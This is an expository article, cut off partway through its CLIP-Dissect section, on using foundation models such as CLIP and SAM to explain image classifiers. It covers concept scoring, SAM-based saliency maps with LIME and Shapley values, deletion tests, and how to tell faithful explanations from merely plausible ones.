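# Using foundation models such as CLIP and SAM to explain vision models

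## What CLIP, SAM and related models contribute to an explanation

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as the species of a bird. It computes the label using millions of learned weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading those weights about why a picture got its label. Researchers in explainable AI try to recover some of the reasons. Their methods may highlight the parts of the image that influenced the prediction, attach a word to a single neuron, or produce a sentence of justification. Since OpenAI published CLIP in 2021, many of these methods have used a foundation model for part of this work. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data that people can use for many different tasks.

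These explanations involve two models that are easy to confuse. The target model is the one whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain, and the helper model is the foundation model that supplies material for the explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "goldfinch" and a researcher wants to know why. The researcher runs the same photograph through CLIP, which scores how well a phrase fits an image. The phrase "a bird with a yellow belly" gets a high score, and the researcher reports that the classifier recognised the goldfinch by its yellow belly. In this example, the classifier is the target model and CLIP is the helper model.

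A high CLIP score for "yellow belly" doesn't show that the classifier used the yellow belly to recognise a goldfinch. CLIP computes the score from the photograph and the phrase, without using the classifier. The score would be the same if the classifier had output "penguin", or if it recognised goldfinches by the thistles they perch on. To support a claim about the classifier, a method needs a further link between the two models. For example, it might record which of the classifier's neurons respond when CLIP's score rises, or measure how far the classifier's confidence falls when the yellow region is removed. Much of the debate over these methods is about whether that link is valid.

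### How CLIP matches words to images

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step compared every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every caption in it, which makes about a billion combinations. The training is called contrastive because it adjusted both encoders to make the embeddings of real pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar.

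The CLIP team first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. Training it to match whole captions to images was far more efficient. However, this objective does not tie particular words to particular regions of the image, which matters for anyone using CLIP to say that a *belly* is *yellow*.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. With $I_x$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $T_t$ for the embedding of text $t$, it is

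$$s(x,t)=\frac{I_x\cdot T_t}{\lVert I_x\rVert\,\lVert T_t\rVert}$$

and it lies between −1 and 1. To choose among several captions $t_1,\dots,t_M$, CLIP multiplies each similarity by a learned scale factor $\alpha$ and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(t_j\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,s(x,t_j)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp\big(\alpha\,s(x,t_k)\big)}$$

Radford and colleagues capped $\alpha$ at 100. The following example uses that value and invented similarities for the goldfinch photograph.

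| Caption | Cosine similarity | Probability among three captions | Probability without the yellow-belly caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a bird with a yellow belly" | 0.29 | 95.2% | – |
| "a bird with a red crest" | 0.26 | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| "a city street at night" | 0.20 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

Small differences in similarity become near-certain probabilities. The probabilities always add up to one over the captions the user supplied, so when the right caption is missing, the closest of the others gets a probability near one. The goldfinch has no red crest, yet "a bird with a red crest" gets 99.8%. A method can avoid this by using the raw similarities, but then someone has to choose the threshold above which a concept counts as present. Either way, an explanation can only use words or phrases from a given list, called the concept set.

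Given class names as captions, CLIP can classify images into categories it wasn't trained on, which is known as zero-shot labelling. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark with 1,000 categories, it reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. This matched the original ResNet-50, a widely used classifier trained on those images. The result is a large part of why explanation researchers trust CLIP to match words to images.

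CLIP's accuracy depends on how the captions are worded. Putting the class name in "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 different phrasings added another 3.5. A class name alone can also be ambiguous, as with "crane", since ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. Accuracy also varied by subject, and counting objects was among the weaknesses.

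### How SAM cuts up an image, and what SAM 3 adds

CLIP gives a score for a whole picture, while SAM, Meta's Segment Anything Model, outlines individual objects. A user indicates a location with a click or a box, and SAM returns a mask that marks every pixel of the object there, without naming the object.

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes a model, SAM, with a heavy image encoder that runs once per picture and a light decoder that combines the encoded picture with a user's click to produce a mask in about 50 milliseconds. A single click is often ambiguous, since a point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it. A model with only one output would average these possibilities into a blurred mask, so SAM returns three masks, typically a whole, a part and a smaller part, each with an estimate of its quality. Only the best of the three counted towards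 the error during training, so the other two could cover other readings of the click.

The masks have no names because the team did not record any when it collected the data. Professional annotators clicked on objects, and their instructions suggested that they mark things they could name. As SAM improved, the team used it to generate masks automatically, and the final dataset contains only automatic masks, 1.1 billion of them on 11 million images. The team also tried text prompts, using CLIP embeddings, but called the attempt exploratory and "not entirely robust".

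To segment a whole image without human clicks, SAM takes a regular grid of 32 × 32 points as prompts. The procedure keeps masks with high estimated quality, drops those whose outline shifts when the cut-off between object and background moves a little, and removes duplicates, which leaves about 100 masks per image. These masks can overlap, as when one covers a bird and another covers its wing, and some pixels may belong to no mask. A method that needs non-overlapping segments must treat the wing either as its own segment or as part of the bird, and it makes this choice without using the target model. If the target model relies on something that has no outline, such as an overall greenish cast in the photograph, no single SAM segment will correspond to it.

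SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes words. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, built it to accept a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", an example region from an image, or both, and to return a mask for every matching object. The training data included 4 million distinct phrases, among them deliberately difficult ones that name something absent from the picture. One part of the network estimates only whether the concept occurs anywhere in the image. Another estimates, for each candidate region, whether the region matches on the supposition that the concept does occur. The final score is the product:

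$$\text{score}_i = p(\text{concept present})\times p(\text{region } i \text{ matches}\mid\text{concept present})$$

A region with a match value of 0.9 in an image with a presence value of 0.1 gets a score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and is discarded. For explanation, this is better than choosing among CLIP captions because the result can be that the concept is absent.

SAM 3 scored 48.8 in mask average precision on LVIS, a dataset with a large vocabulary of object categories, without having been trained on it. The best earlier system scored 38.5. Mask average precision measures agreement with human-drawn masks from 0 to 100, and penalises both missed objects and false detections. Some of the remaining difficulty comes from ambiguous language. Carion and colleagues point out that "mouse" has two meanings, "large" is subjective, and people disagree on whether a mirror includes its frame. They had three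 experts annotate the test images so that more than one reading could count as correct. People would presumably also disagree on where a goldfinch's "yellow belly" ends.

### Detectors, language models and image generators

Before SAM 3, researchers usually used a detector to locate a named object. Grounding DINO takes an image and a text phrase and returns bounding boxes around the objects that match the phrase. SAM accepts boxes as input, so running the two models in sequence produces a mask from a phrase. The survey *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method that uses Grounding DINO's boxes to show where each concept in an explanation is supposed to be in the image.

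Multimodal language models such as LLaVA answer questions about an image in free text. Explanation methods use them to label the concepts in an image or to write a rationale for a prediction.

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion generate images from a text description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. A researcher can use one to place the same object on different backgrounds and compare the classifier's outputs, or to edit a photograph just enough to change the classifier's prediction. The edited photograph is called a counterfactual image.

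### What explanation methods needed before

Models such as CLIP and SAM replace considerable human labour, most clearly in naming neurons. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) wanted to find which neurons in a classifier respond to concepts a person can name, so they needed images with every pixel already labelled. They merged several existing collections into a dataset called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts across scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and more than 60,000 images by the count in *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019). A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

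The method treats each neuron as if it were an attempt to outline a concept. (In these networks a "neuron" is a filter that produces a grid of activations, one for each location in the image.) Bau and colleagues ran all of Broden through the target model and recorded the activations. For each neuron $k$ they set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, enlarged the grid to the size of the image, and kept the region $M_k(x)$ above the threshold. Then they compared this region with the human-labelled region $L_c(x)$ for every concept $c$, summing over the images:

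$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04, and it was named after its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is low. For example, if a neuron's active regions cover 1,000 pixels, the regions labeled "dog" cover 3,000, and the two share 200, then the union is 3,800 pixels and the ratio is about 0.053. The neuron counts as a dog detector even though four fifths of its active pixels are not labeled "dog". The team reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable.

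Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic names for neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, compared with 91% of the names written by people. In the earliest layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. Both comparisons cover only neurons that raters had already found interpretable, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

Bau and colleagues also mixed the 256 neurons of that last layer with a random rotation. This preserves the layer's information, so a suitably adjusted network can classify exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. The network's original neurons therefore lined up unusually well with nameable concepts, so it was sensible to try naming them.

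A neuron that responds to something absent from the Broden dataset cannot get the right name, and adding a concept means labelling pixels by hand. In 2020 Bau and co-workers replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, but that model had its own fixed vocabulary and needed dense labels for training. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP instead. Because CLIP can score any phrase against any image, the probing images no longer need labels and the list of words can be any length. Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common English words.

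Saliency maps show how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. Well-known methods for making them, such as LIME, hide parts of the image and record how the prediction changes. Hiding pixels one at a time is impractical, so these methods group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into "superpixels". Superpixels follow edges and colours rather than objects, so a goldfinch with black wings and a yellow body is split into patches, one of which may include some of the background. SAM provides regions that people recognise as objects.

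Concept-based explanations used to require people to label the concepts. Concept bottleneck models, which score named concepts and predict the class from those scores alone, depended on datasets with concept labels, and few datasets have them. A helper model can now produce a surrogate label, which is a concept label made without a human annotator, for any image and any phrase.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

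Researchers distinguish two properties of explanations, and whether an explanation is good depends on which one is needed. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what the target model computes. Plausibility is how right it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

If the goldfinch classifier really does rely on thistles, "It has a yellow belly" is a plausible but unfaithful explanation. "There is a thistle" is faithful, but a birdwatcher might well reject it as a silly explanation, even though the fault lies with the classifier. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collect several warnings against confusing plausibility with faithfulness, which they call "correctness". One warning concerns saliency maps that look much like the output of a simple edge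 detector. A viewer sees the outline of the bird, finds it reasonable, and concludes that the map has explained the classifier's decision.

Helper models plausibly make it easier to mistake an explanation that looks right for one that is correct. SAM returns neat outlines of objects and CLIP returns sensible words for photographs, whatever the target model is doing. An explanation built from these outputs will tend to look right even when it doesn't reflect the target model, so looking right is weaker evidence than it used to be.

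It also matters whether an explanation is added after training or built into the model. Post-hoc methods add one after training, as in the goldfinch example. Other models produce an explanation by design because they compute the prediction from something readable. A concept bottleneck model predicts the class from concept scores, so a report of those scores is faithful in the sense that the prediction depends on them. But if CLIP supplies the scores, it becomes part of the target model, and the scores may be mislabeled. The score named "yellow belly" affects the prediction but may not track yellow bellies. Kazmierczak and colleagues list this as an open problem called "spurious explanations", which rest on associations from the foundation model's training rather than on what is in the image.

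### How often researchers measure

*Explainability and vision foundation models* (2025), a survey by Kazmierczak and colleagues, covers 122 papers published up to January 2025. Of these, 76 present models that are explainable by design, 20 present post-hoc methods, and 26 try to explain the foundation models themselves. Only 36% of the methods came with a quantitative evaluation, compared with about 58% in earlier explanation research, a figure the survey takes from a review by Nauta and colleagues. These numbers are from the survey's preprint; *Information Fusion* published the survey in October 2025.

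The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers differ. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced all kinds of explanation methods, for text and tables as well as images. The newer corpus includes about 30 papers in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, and Kazmierczak and colleagues note that such explanations are hard to score. Some of the drop may come from this difference. The older standard was not high either, since one in three of the papers in Nauta and colleagues' review offered only hand-picked examples.

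Another reason not to rely on the 36% is that a quantitative evaluation need not measure faithfulness. The standard score for written rationales is their similarity to human-written ones. This measures plausibility, and a model could score well with no connection to the classifier. The popular scores for counterfactual images measure image quality and how close the edited image stays to the original. The survey classes these as measures of trustworthiness, which seems generous because a small, realistic edit can still reveal little about why the classifier changed its answer. The deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because it removes the image parts that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the target model's prediction falls.

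The table sets out the main uses of helper models. Most of the tests in the last column are ones Kazmierczak and colleagues found in use. Oikarinen and Weng proposed the test on output neurons, and Carion and colleagues applied the comparison with human-drawn masks to SAM 3.

| Helper model | What it supplies | What the method assumes of it | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, for naming neurons | A word for each neuron | Its scores rank the right word highest on the probing images, and the concept set contains that word | Naming output neurons, whose class is known |
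| CLIP or Grounding DINO, for concept scores | Concept scores or labels for each image | A high score for a phrase means that the thing is in the image | Mostly selected examples; sometimes a deletion test or a count of how few concepts the explanation uses |
| SAM | Segments for a saliency map | Its segments match the units on which the target model relies | Deletion test |
| SAM 3 | Masks for a named concept | It finds the concept where it occurs and returns nothing where it does not | Comparison with human-drawn masks, which leaves out the target model |
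| Multimodal language model | A written rationale | The text gives the target model's reasons and not just a sensible reading of the image | Similarity to human-written rationales |
| Diffusion generator, for counterfactual images | A minimally edited image | The edit changes one relevant thing and leaves the rest alone | Image quality and closeness to the original |
| Diffusion generator, for test images | Images of an object in chosen settings | The images show what the description asks for | Inspection of examples |

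## Saliency maps built from SAM segments, tested by removing parts of the image

Perturbation methods such as LIME hide many different combinations of image segments, run the target model on each altered image, and estimate how much each segment contributes to the score. SAM supplies only the segments, and the target model supplies all the scores. The choice of segments still matters a great deal, because a method can't measure how much a thistle contributes if it never hides the thistle separately.

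### How LIME and the Shapley value assign importance

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, first divides the image into segments. It then makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of segments painted over in black or in an average colour, and runs the target model on every copy. Finally it fits a linear model to the scores. Let $z$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which segments are visible in a copy, $f(x_z)$ the target model's score for that copy, and $m(z)$ the number of hidden segments. LIME chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

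$$\sum_z e^{-m(z)/\sigma^2}\Big(f(x_z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

The exponential term gives more influence to copies with few hidden segments, since these are closest to the original image. The parameter $\sigma$ controls how much more influence they get. The weight $w_i$ is the importance of segment $i$, and the explanation usually shows the few segments with the largest weights.

A linear model assumes that a segment adds the same amount to the score whatever else is visible. A classifier may instead respond weakly to the bird or the thistle alone and strongly to both together. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging a segment's effect over all the combinations in which it could appear. With $N$ for the set of $n$ segments and $u(S)$ for the target model's score when only the segments in $S$ are visible, the value of segment $i$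 is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k}}\sum_{\substack{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}\\|S|=k}}\big[u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S)\big]$$

Suppose the goldfinch photograph has three segments, and the classifier returns these invented scores for "goldfinch":

| Visible segments | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Sky | 0.05 |
| Bird | 0.22 |
| Bird and sky | 0.25 |
| Thistle | 0.42 |
| Thistle and sky | 0.45 |
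| Bird and thistle | 0.92 |
| All three | 0.95 |

The bird adds 0.20 to an empty image. With one other segment visible, it adds 0.20 if that segment is the sky and 0.50 if it is the thistle, for an average of 0.35. With both other segments visible, it adds 0.50. The bird's Shapley value is the average of 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50, which is 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.55 for the thistle and 0.03 for the sky.

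The three values add up to 0.93, exactly the difference between the full image and the empty one. Hiding each segment on its own in the full image would give drops of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.03. These add up to 1.23 because they count the joint effect of the bird and the thistle twice. LIME would reproduce the Shapley values here if it gave all eight images equal weight. It usually gives more weight to nearly complete images, so its results for the bird and the thistle would be closer to 0.50 and 0.70.

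The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of segments, and 20 segments already have more than a million combinations. Researchers therefore sample some of the combinations, replace the target model with a faster approximation, or do both.

### How the deletion test scores a map

The deletion test removes segments in order of importance and plots the target model's score after each step. A good ranking should make the score drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. In the example, removing the thistle, then the bird, then the sky lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.25, then 0.05, then 0.02. The area is 0.26 if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. A map that wrongly ranked the bird first would get 0.33. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds segments in the same order, so a larger area is better. The correct ranking gets 0.61 and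 the wrong one gets 0.54.

Both tests query the target model, but they do so by hiding segments, which is also how LIME and Shapley methods find the important ones. If hiding a segment changes the classifier's output for some irrelevant reason, the map and the test will share the same error.

### Explain Any Concept

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, combined SAM segments with Shapley values. They call each segment a "concept", although their method attaches no word to it. After SAM has cut up the image, the target model scores a sample of partly masked copies. A small surrogate model then learns to predict those scores from the list of visible segments:

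$$f'(z)=f_{\text{fc}}\big(h(z)\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{fc}}$ is the target model's own final layer, which the method copies and leaves unchanged. The method trains only $h$, which turns the list $z$ into the features that the final layer takes as input, and it trains a new $h$ for every image. Sun and colleagues then estimate Shapley values from 50,000 samples of the surrogate's output. This takes about four minutes per image, whereas the same sampling on the target model took more than 24 hours for a single image.

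However, the Shapley values now describe the surrogate, and they describe the target model only as far as the surrogate imitates it. Sharing the final layer seems essential to this imitation. Without the shared layer, the insertion score on ImageNet fell from 81.8 to 50.4 out of 100.

The main experiment used ResNet-50 as the target model and ten existing methods as baselines. Seven of them worked on superpixels, so the comparison changed both the segments and how importance was assigned. A separate experiment kept SAM's segments but replaced the surrogate with a plain linear model. The last column below gives the original surrogate's advantage in that experiment.

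| Test | Explain Any Concept | Best baseline | Lead | Advantage of its surrogate over a linear one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | 83.4 | 76.6 (LIME) | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| COCO, insertion | 83.4 | 79.0 (LIME) | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | 23.8 | 25.3 (DeepLIFT) | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| COCO, deletion | 16.6 | 17.0 (DeepLIFT) | 0.4 | 0.7 |

In three of the four rows, the surrogate's advantage is larger than the lead over the best baseline, so SAM's segments may have contributed little in those cases. This comparison is rough, though, because the two experiments don't seem to match. On ImageNet, Explain Any Concept has a deletion score of 23.8 in the first and 12.5 in the second. That 11-point gap, presumably due to different images or settings, is much larger than the 1.5-point lead. The standard deviations that Sun and colleagues report are tiny,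 but they measure variation between repeated runs, not between samples of images, and the paper's main text gives no image count for the comparison.

### DSEG-LIME

A cleaner test of SAM's segments would keep the rest of the method fixed. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, did this with DSEG-LIME, which leaves LIME's regression alone and changes only where the segments come from. Since SAM's masks overlap, the method first has to turn them into a set that doesn't:

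1. It has SAM segment the whole image automatically and discards masks smaller than 500 pixels.
2. For each pair of masks it computes the share of one that lies inside the other, $|s_1\cap s_2|/|s_2|$. If this share exceeds a threshold, $s_2$ becomes a child of $s_1$. A wing becomes a child of the bird.
3. It keeps the masks at the top of this hierarchy and assigns any uncovered pixels to the nearest one.
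4. It runs LIME on the result. A user who wants more detail can have the method split the most important segments into their children and run LIME again.

Knab and colleagues used 100 images, three of them synthetic, and compared SAM with four older algorithms that they tuned to produce a similar number of segments. Each explanation consisted of at most three segments. With EfficientNetB4 as the target model and the standard version of LIME, removing the explanation changed the predicted class in 72 images when the segments came from SAM. With the older algorithms it did so in 33 to 44. The size of this advantage depends heavily on the target model, as a comparison with SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, makes clear:

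| Target model | Predictions changed, SAM segments | Predictions changed, SLIC superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| ViT-384 | 82 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| ConvNeXt | 67 of 100 | 64 of 100 |

The opposite check hides everything in the image except the explanation. SAM had no clear advantage in this check on EfficientNetB4. The prediction stayed the same in 77 images with SAM, compared with 74 for SLIC and 79 for Watershed, another older algorithm.

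Removing segments one at a time gave standard LIME an area under the deletion curve of 1.12 with SAM segments and 0.81 with SLIC segments, so SAM did worse. (These areas can exceed 1 because the horizontal axis is longer than 1.) With three modified versions of LIME, the SAM figure fell to between 0.44 and 0.50, while SLIC stayed at about 0.81. The same gap between standard LIME and its variants appears for the other three target models. Knab and colleagues do not explain the gap, and until someone does, it is hard to rely much on either result.

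They also tried SAM 2, the 2024 successor to SAM, on 50 of the images. Removing the explanation changed the prediction in 34 of them (68%), compared with 21 for SLIC. They report that SAM 2 beats the original SAM on most measures, but they give no results for the original on the same 50 images. On the full set of 100, the original's rate was slightly higher, at 72%. They also say that adjusting the original's settings gives similar segmentations, so using the newer model may not matter much here.

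In another run with 50 images and a ResNet as the target model, Explain Any Concept did better than DSEG-LIME. Removing its explanations changed 38 predictions, compared with 27 for DSEG-LIME, even though its explanations were less than half the size. Both methods use SAM, so much of the difference must come from how they assign importance. Explain Any Concept took 327 seconds per image, compared with 8 for DSEG-LIME. It also needs access to the target model's final layer, while LIME needs only the model's outputs.

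People in both teams' studies preferred the SAM-based maps, but this is evidence of plausibility.

### What else moves the deletion score

An image with a bird-shaped patch of grey is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so when the score drops, the cause may be the missing bird or the odd patch. A method's rank can therefore depend on how the researcher fills the hidden area, as two checks in *Beyond Pixels* show. Both keep the explanation visible and test whether the prediction stays the same, but the second uses an altered background. Watershed did best on the first check, preserving the prediction for 79 images, but fell to 24 on the second. SAM fell less, from 77 to 63. Explain Any Concept fell from 35 of 50 images to one.

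The effect is even clearer in scanned documents. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned pages into 16 types and used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel algorithms, SLIC and Quickshift, with regular grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, but did not test SAM. They also ran LIME repeatedly on each image and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means perfect agreement.

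| Segments | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.43 |
| SLIC | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.79 |
| Text boxes only | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.93 |
| Text boxes, with the rest of the page as one segment | 0.179 | 0.359 | 0.88 |

The last two rows use the same classifier and text boxes. Adding one segment for the rest of the page turned the best deletion score in the study into the worst. A likely reason is that LIME can now black out the paper, and text boxes on black paper look nothing like a real invoice. Telnoff and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

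Quickshift's deletion score beat SLIC's, even though its rankings changed a lot from run to run and so can't all have been right. The classifier's confidence probably collapses when almost anything is removed from a page, so even a poor ranking gets a low area under the deletion curve. The problem shows up in Quickshift's insertion score of 0.080, so researchers who report only deletion would miss it. Comparing each ranking with a random ordering of the same segments would be a useful control.

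Segment size also affects the score. Knab and colleagues tried DETR, an older model that can also segment images, on the same 50 images as SAM 2. They judged its segments worse than SAM's, and its explanations were about twice as large. Yet removing the explanation changed 34 predictions with either model, and keeping only the explanation preserved 43 predictions with DETR and 39 with SAM 2. A larger explanation covers more of the evidence in the image, so it has an advantage on both checks whether or not its outlines make sense.

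Tuning the algorithms to a similar number of segments, as Knab and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve this. On EfficientNetB4, SAM's explanations were only slightly larger than SLIC's, so size alone is unlikely to explain SAM's 72 changed predictions against SLIC's 39. It probably matters more that SAM's segments cover whole objects. When the method split the most important segments into their parts, its explanations stayed almost the same size on average, but the number of changed predictions fell from 72 to 45. A classifier may still recognise a bird if the test removes its body and leaves its head, but almost any bird classifier will fail if the entire bird is removed. That failure is therefore weak evidence of whether the classifier was using the beak, the colour or the texture of the feathers.

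Knab and colleagues suggest that a generative model could fill the hidden area with something more natural. This would help with grey patches but add a second helper model. If the generator painted another small bird into the gap, the score would stay high and the original bird would look unimportant.

### When the classifier doesn't rely on whole objects

The Shapley values don't show whether the target model relies on the units that SAM outlines. Suppose SAM had returned the bird and the thistle as one segment. With the same scores as before, that segment's Shapley value would be 0.90 and the sky's would still be 0.03. The values would still add up to 0.93, and the map would highlight a goldfinch on a thistle. A viewer would naturally conclude that the classifier recognised the bird, even though the thistle contributed more.

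Shapley values add up to the whole change in score for any choice of segments, so their total can't reveal a poor choice. A bad fit in LIME's linear model can hint at one. On documents, Telnoff and colleagues found that this model explained only 22% of the variation in the classifier's scores with SLIC segments and 56% with text boxes. Even a good fit wouldn't show which feature inside a segment mattered.

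Small features are the easiest for a saliency map to miss. Many pages in the document collection carry identification codes that differ by document type, and earlier research had found that classifiers rely on these codes in 25% to 50% of predictions. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 pages and found that LIME ranked the code as the most important segment on 15 of them when the segments were text boxes. With SLIC superpixels, LIME ranked the code among the top five segments on only 5 of those 15 pages, and the code's average rank on the other 10 was about 39. The superpixels had merged the code with the surrounding paper, which diluted its effect. Someone who relied on the SLIC maps would probably have missed that the classifier was using the code as a shortcut.

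The study shows what happens when the decisive feature is smaller than a segment, though not how SAM would do on these pages. DSEG-LIME discards masks under 500 pixels, about 22 by 22, so a small code, a watermark or a bird's eye may not get its own segment. For a photograph of a hermit crab on sand in *Beyond Pixels*, SAM returned the whole image as a single segment, which left LIME with nothing to rank, while SLIC still produced a usable result.

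Texture is harder to test because smaller segments don't isolate it. Knab and colleagues explained EfficientNetB4's prediction of "zebra" for a cross between a horse and a zebra. The first map highlighted the entire animal. After the method split the animal into parts, the map highlighted the striped ones, which is more informative. But hiding a striped leg removes both the leg and the stripes. To test the stripes separately, a researcher would have to change the coat and keep the leg, which isn't possible by switching segments on and off.

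A saliency map can highlight part of the background if that part has its own segment. In another example, Knab and colleagues used DSEG-LIME to explain CLIP's label "land mammal" for a photograph, and the map highlighted a mountain behind the deer. But the method assigns any pixel that no segment covers to the nearest segment, so a strip of grass may be counted as part of the deer. Blur or a colour cast has no segment, so the map can't show its effect separately.

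A measure of *completeness* is missing here. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), which also uses SAM to find concepts, defines completeness as the extent to which a set of concepts is sufficient to explain the model's predictions. Such a measure could show that SAM's segments leave out something the classifier relies on, which a ranking of those segments cannot show.

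### Maps of where a named concept lies

The maps so far show that a region matters, and the viewer has to guess whether its colour, shape or texture is responsible. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, use CLIP to add the word. Their method trains an aligner, a small network that carries the target model's features into CLIP's embedding space. For each ImageNet picture, the aligner takes the average activation of every channel in the target model's layers and learns to output the embedding that CLIP's image encoder would give. With $v$ for these averages, $a$ for the aligner and $T_t$ for CLIP's embedding of the phrase $t$, the score for the concept is

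$$c_t=a(v)\cdot T_t$$

The method then computes how strongly $c_t$ would change with each activation map $A_k$, averages this over the map to get a weight $\beta_k$, and adds up the weighted maps. Setting negative values to zero gives the region:

$$R_t=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\beta_k A_k\Big)$$

This links the map to the target model, since both the activations and the gradients pass through it. But a region for "yellow" only shows where the classifier has information that the aligner can use to predict CLIP's representation of yellow. The classifier may not use that information to choose a label.

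CE-FAM therefore measures the concept's contribution separately. It takes the 20 channels that matter most for the concept, replaces their values one by one with the average over all channels, and records how far the class probability falls. This deletion test changes the target model's features, so it avoids grey patches in the image. But a channel can serve several concepts, so another concept may account for part of the fall.

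Kuroki and Yamasaki tested the regions by comparing them with human-drawn masks in Broden. They measured the overlap at many thresholds and rescaled the result so that 0 corresponds to a random map and 1 to an ideal one. A score above 0.5 counted as a hit. On ResNet-50, CE-FAM had a hit rate of 25%, compared with 20% for regions from single neurons that CLIP-Dissect had named. The rates were 44% and 22% for whole objects, but 11% and 27% for colours. The test used the best of each method's top four candidate regions, which raised the rates. With only the top candidate, the averages fell to 15% and 11%.

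Human-drawn masks are also a doubtful standard for judging saliency maps. If a classifier detects dogs from their faces alone, an accurate map for "dog" should cover only the face, but it would score lower for missing the body.

No such standard exists for the contributions, so Kuroki and Yamasaki judged them by looking at examples. In one, ResNet-50 had labelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to the correct label. When they masked the yellow patches, the classifier switched to "indigo bunting". Masking tests whether yellow actually counted against the correct label in the target model, and repeating the test on hundreds of misclassified images would show how often the contributions are right.

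CLIP can also produce heat maps for a phrase without any aligner, but those maps explain only CLIP. CLIP's transformer version divides an image into patches and collects information from them in a separate vector, the class token. CLIP compares only the final class token with the text to compute its similarity score. Some methods compare the features of each patch with the text and colour the patches that match. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP* that such a map can highlight features that had no influence on the score. Their method uses the score's gradients to weight the features in CLIP's attention layers. It also weights each location by a softened form of CLIP's attention, because the original attention concentrates on very few patches.

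Zhao and colleagues test their maps by deleting and inserting pixels and measuring the change in CLIP's similarity score. This is the right test when CLIP is the model being explained, such as when CLIP itself labels the images. Neither the maps nor the scores provide information about a separate classifier.

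## Naming neurons with CLIP, tested on neurons whose meaning is known

A saliency map explains one prediction, but a neuron's name is a claim about all images, so a neuron named "thistle" should respond to thistles in any photograph. Nobody knows the right name for most neurons, but the last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class, trained to respond to that class. Researchers can run a naming method on this layer without revealing which neuron belongs to which class, then count how many names are correct. Oikarinen and Weng made this the main test of CLIP-Dissect.

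### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

The method needs a target model, a set of probing images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ without labels, and a concept set of words $t_1,\dots,t_M$. It has three steps:

1. CLIP encodes every image and every word. The inner products of the embeddings form a matrix with one row per image and one column per word, $P_{im}=I_{x_i}\cdot T_{t_m}$.
2. The target model processes the same images. For neuron $k$, the method averages the activation over all locations in each image. The resulting $N$ numbers are the neuron's activation vector.
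3. A matching function compares the activation vector with each column of the matrix, and the word with the highest score becomes the neuron's name.

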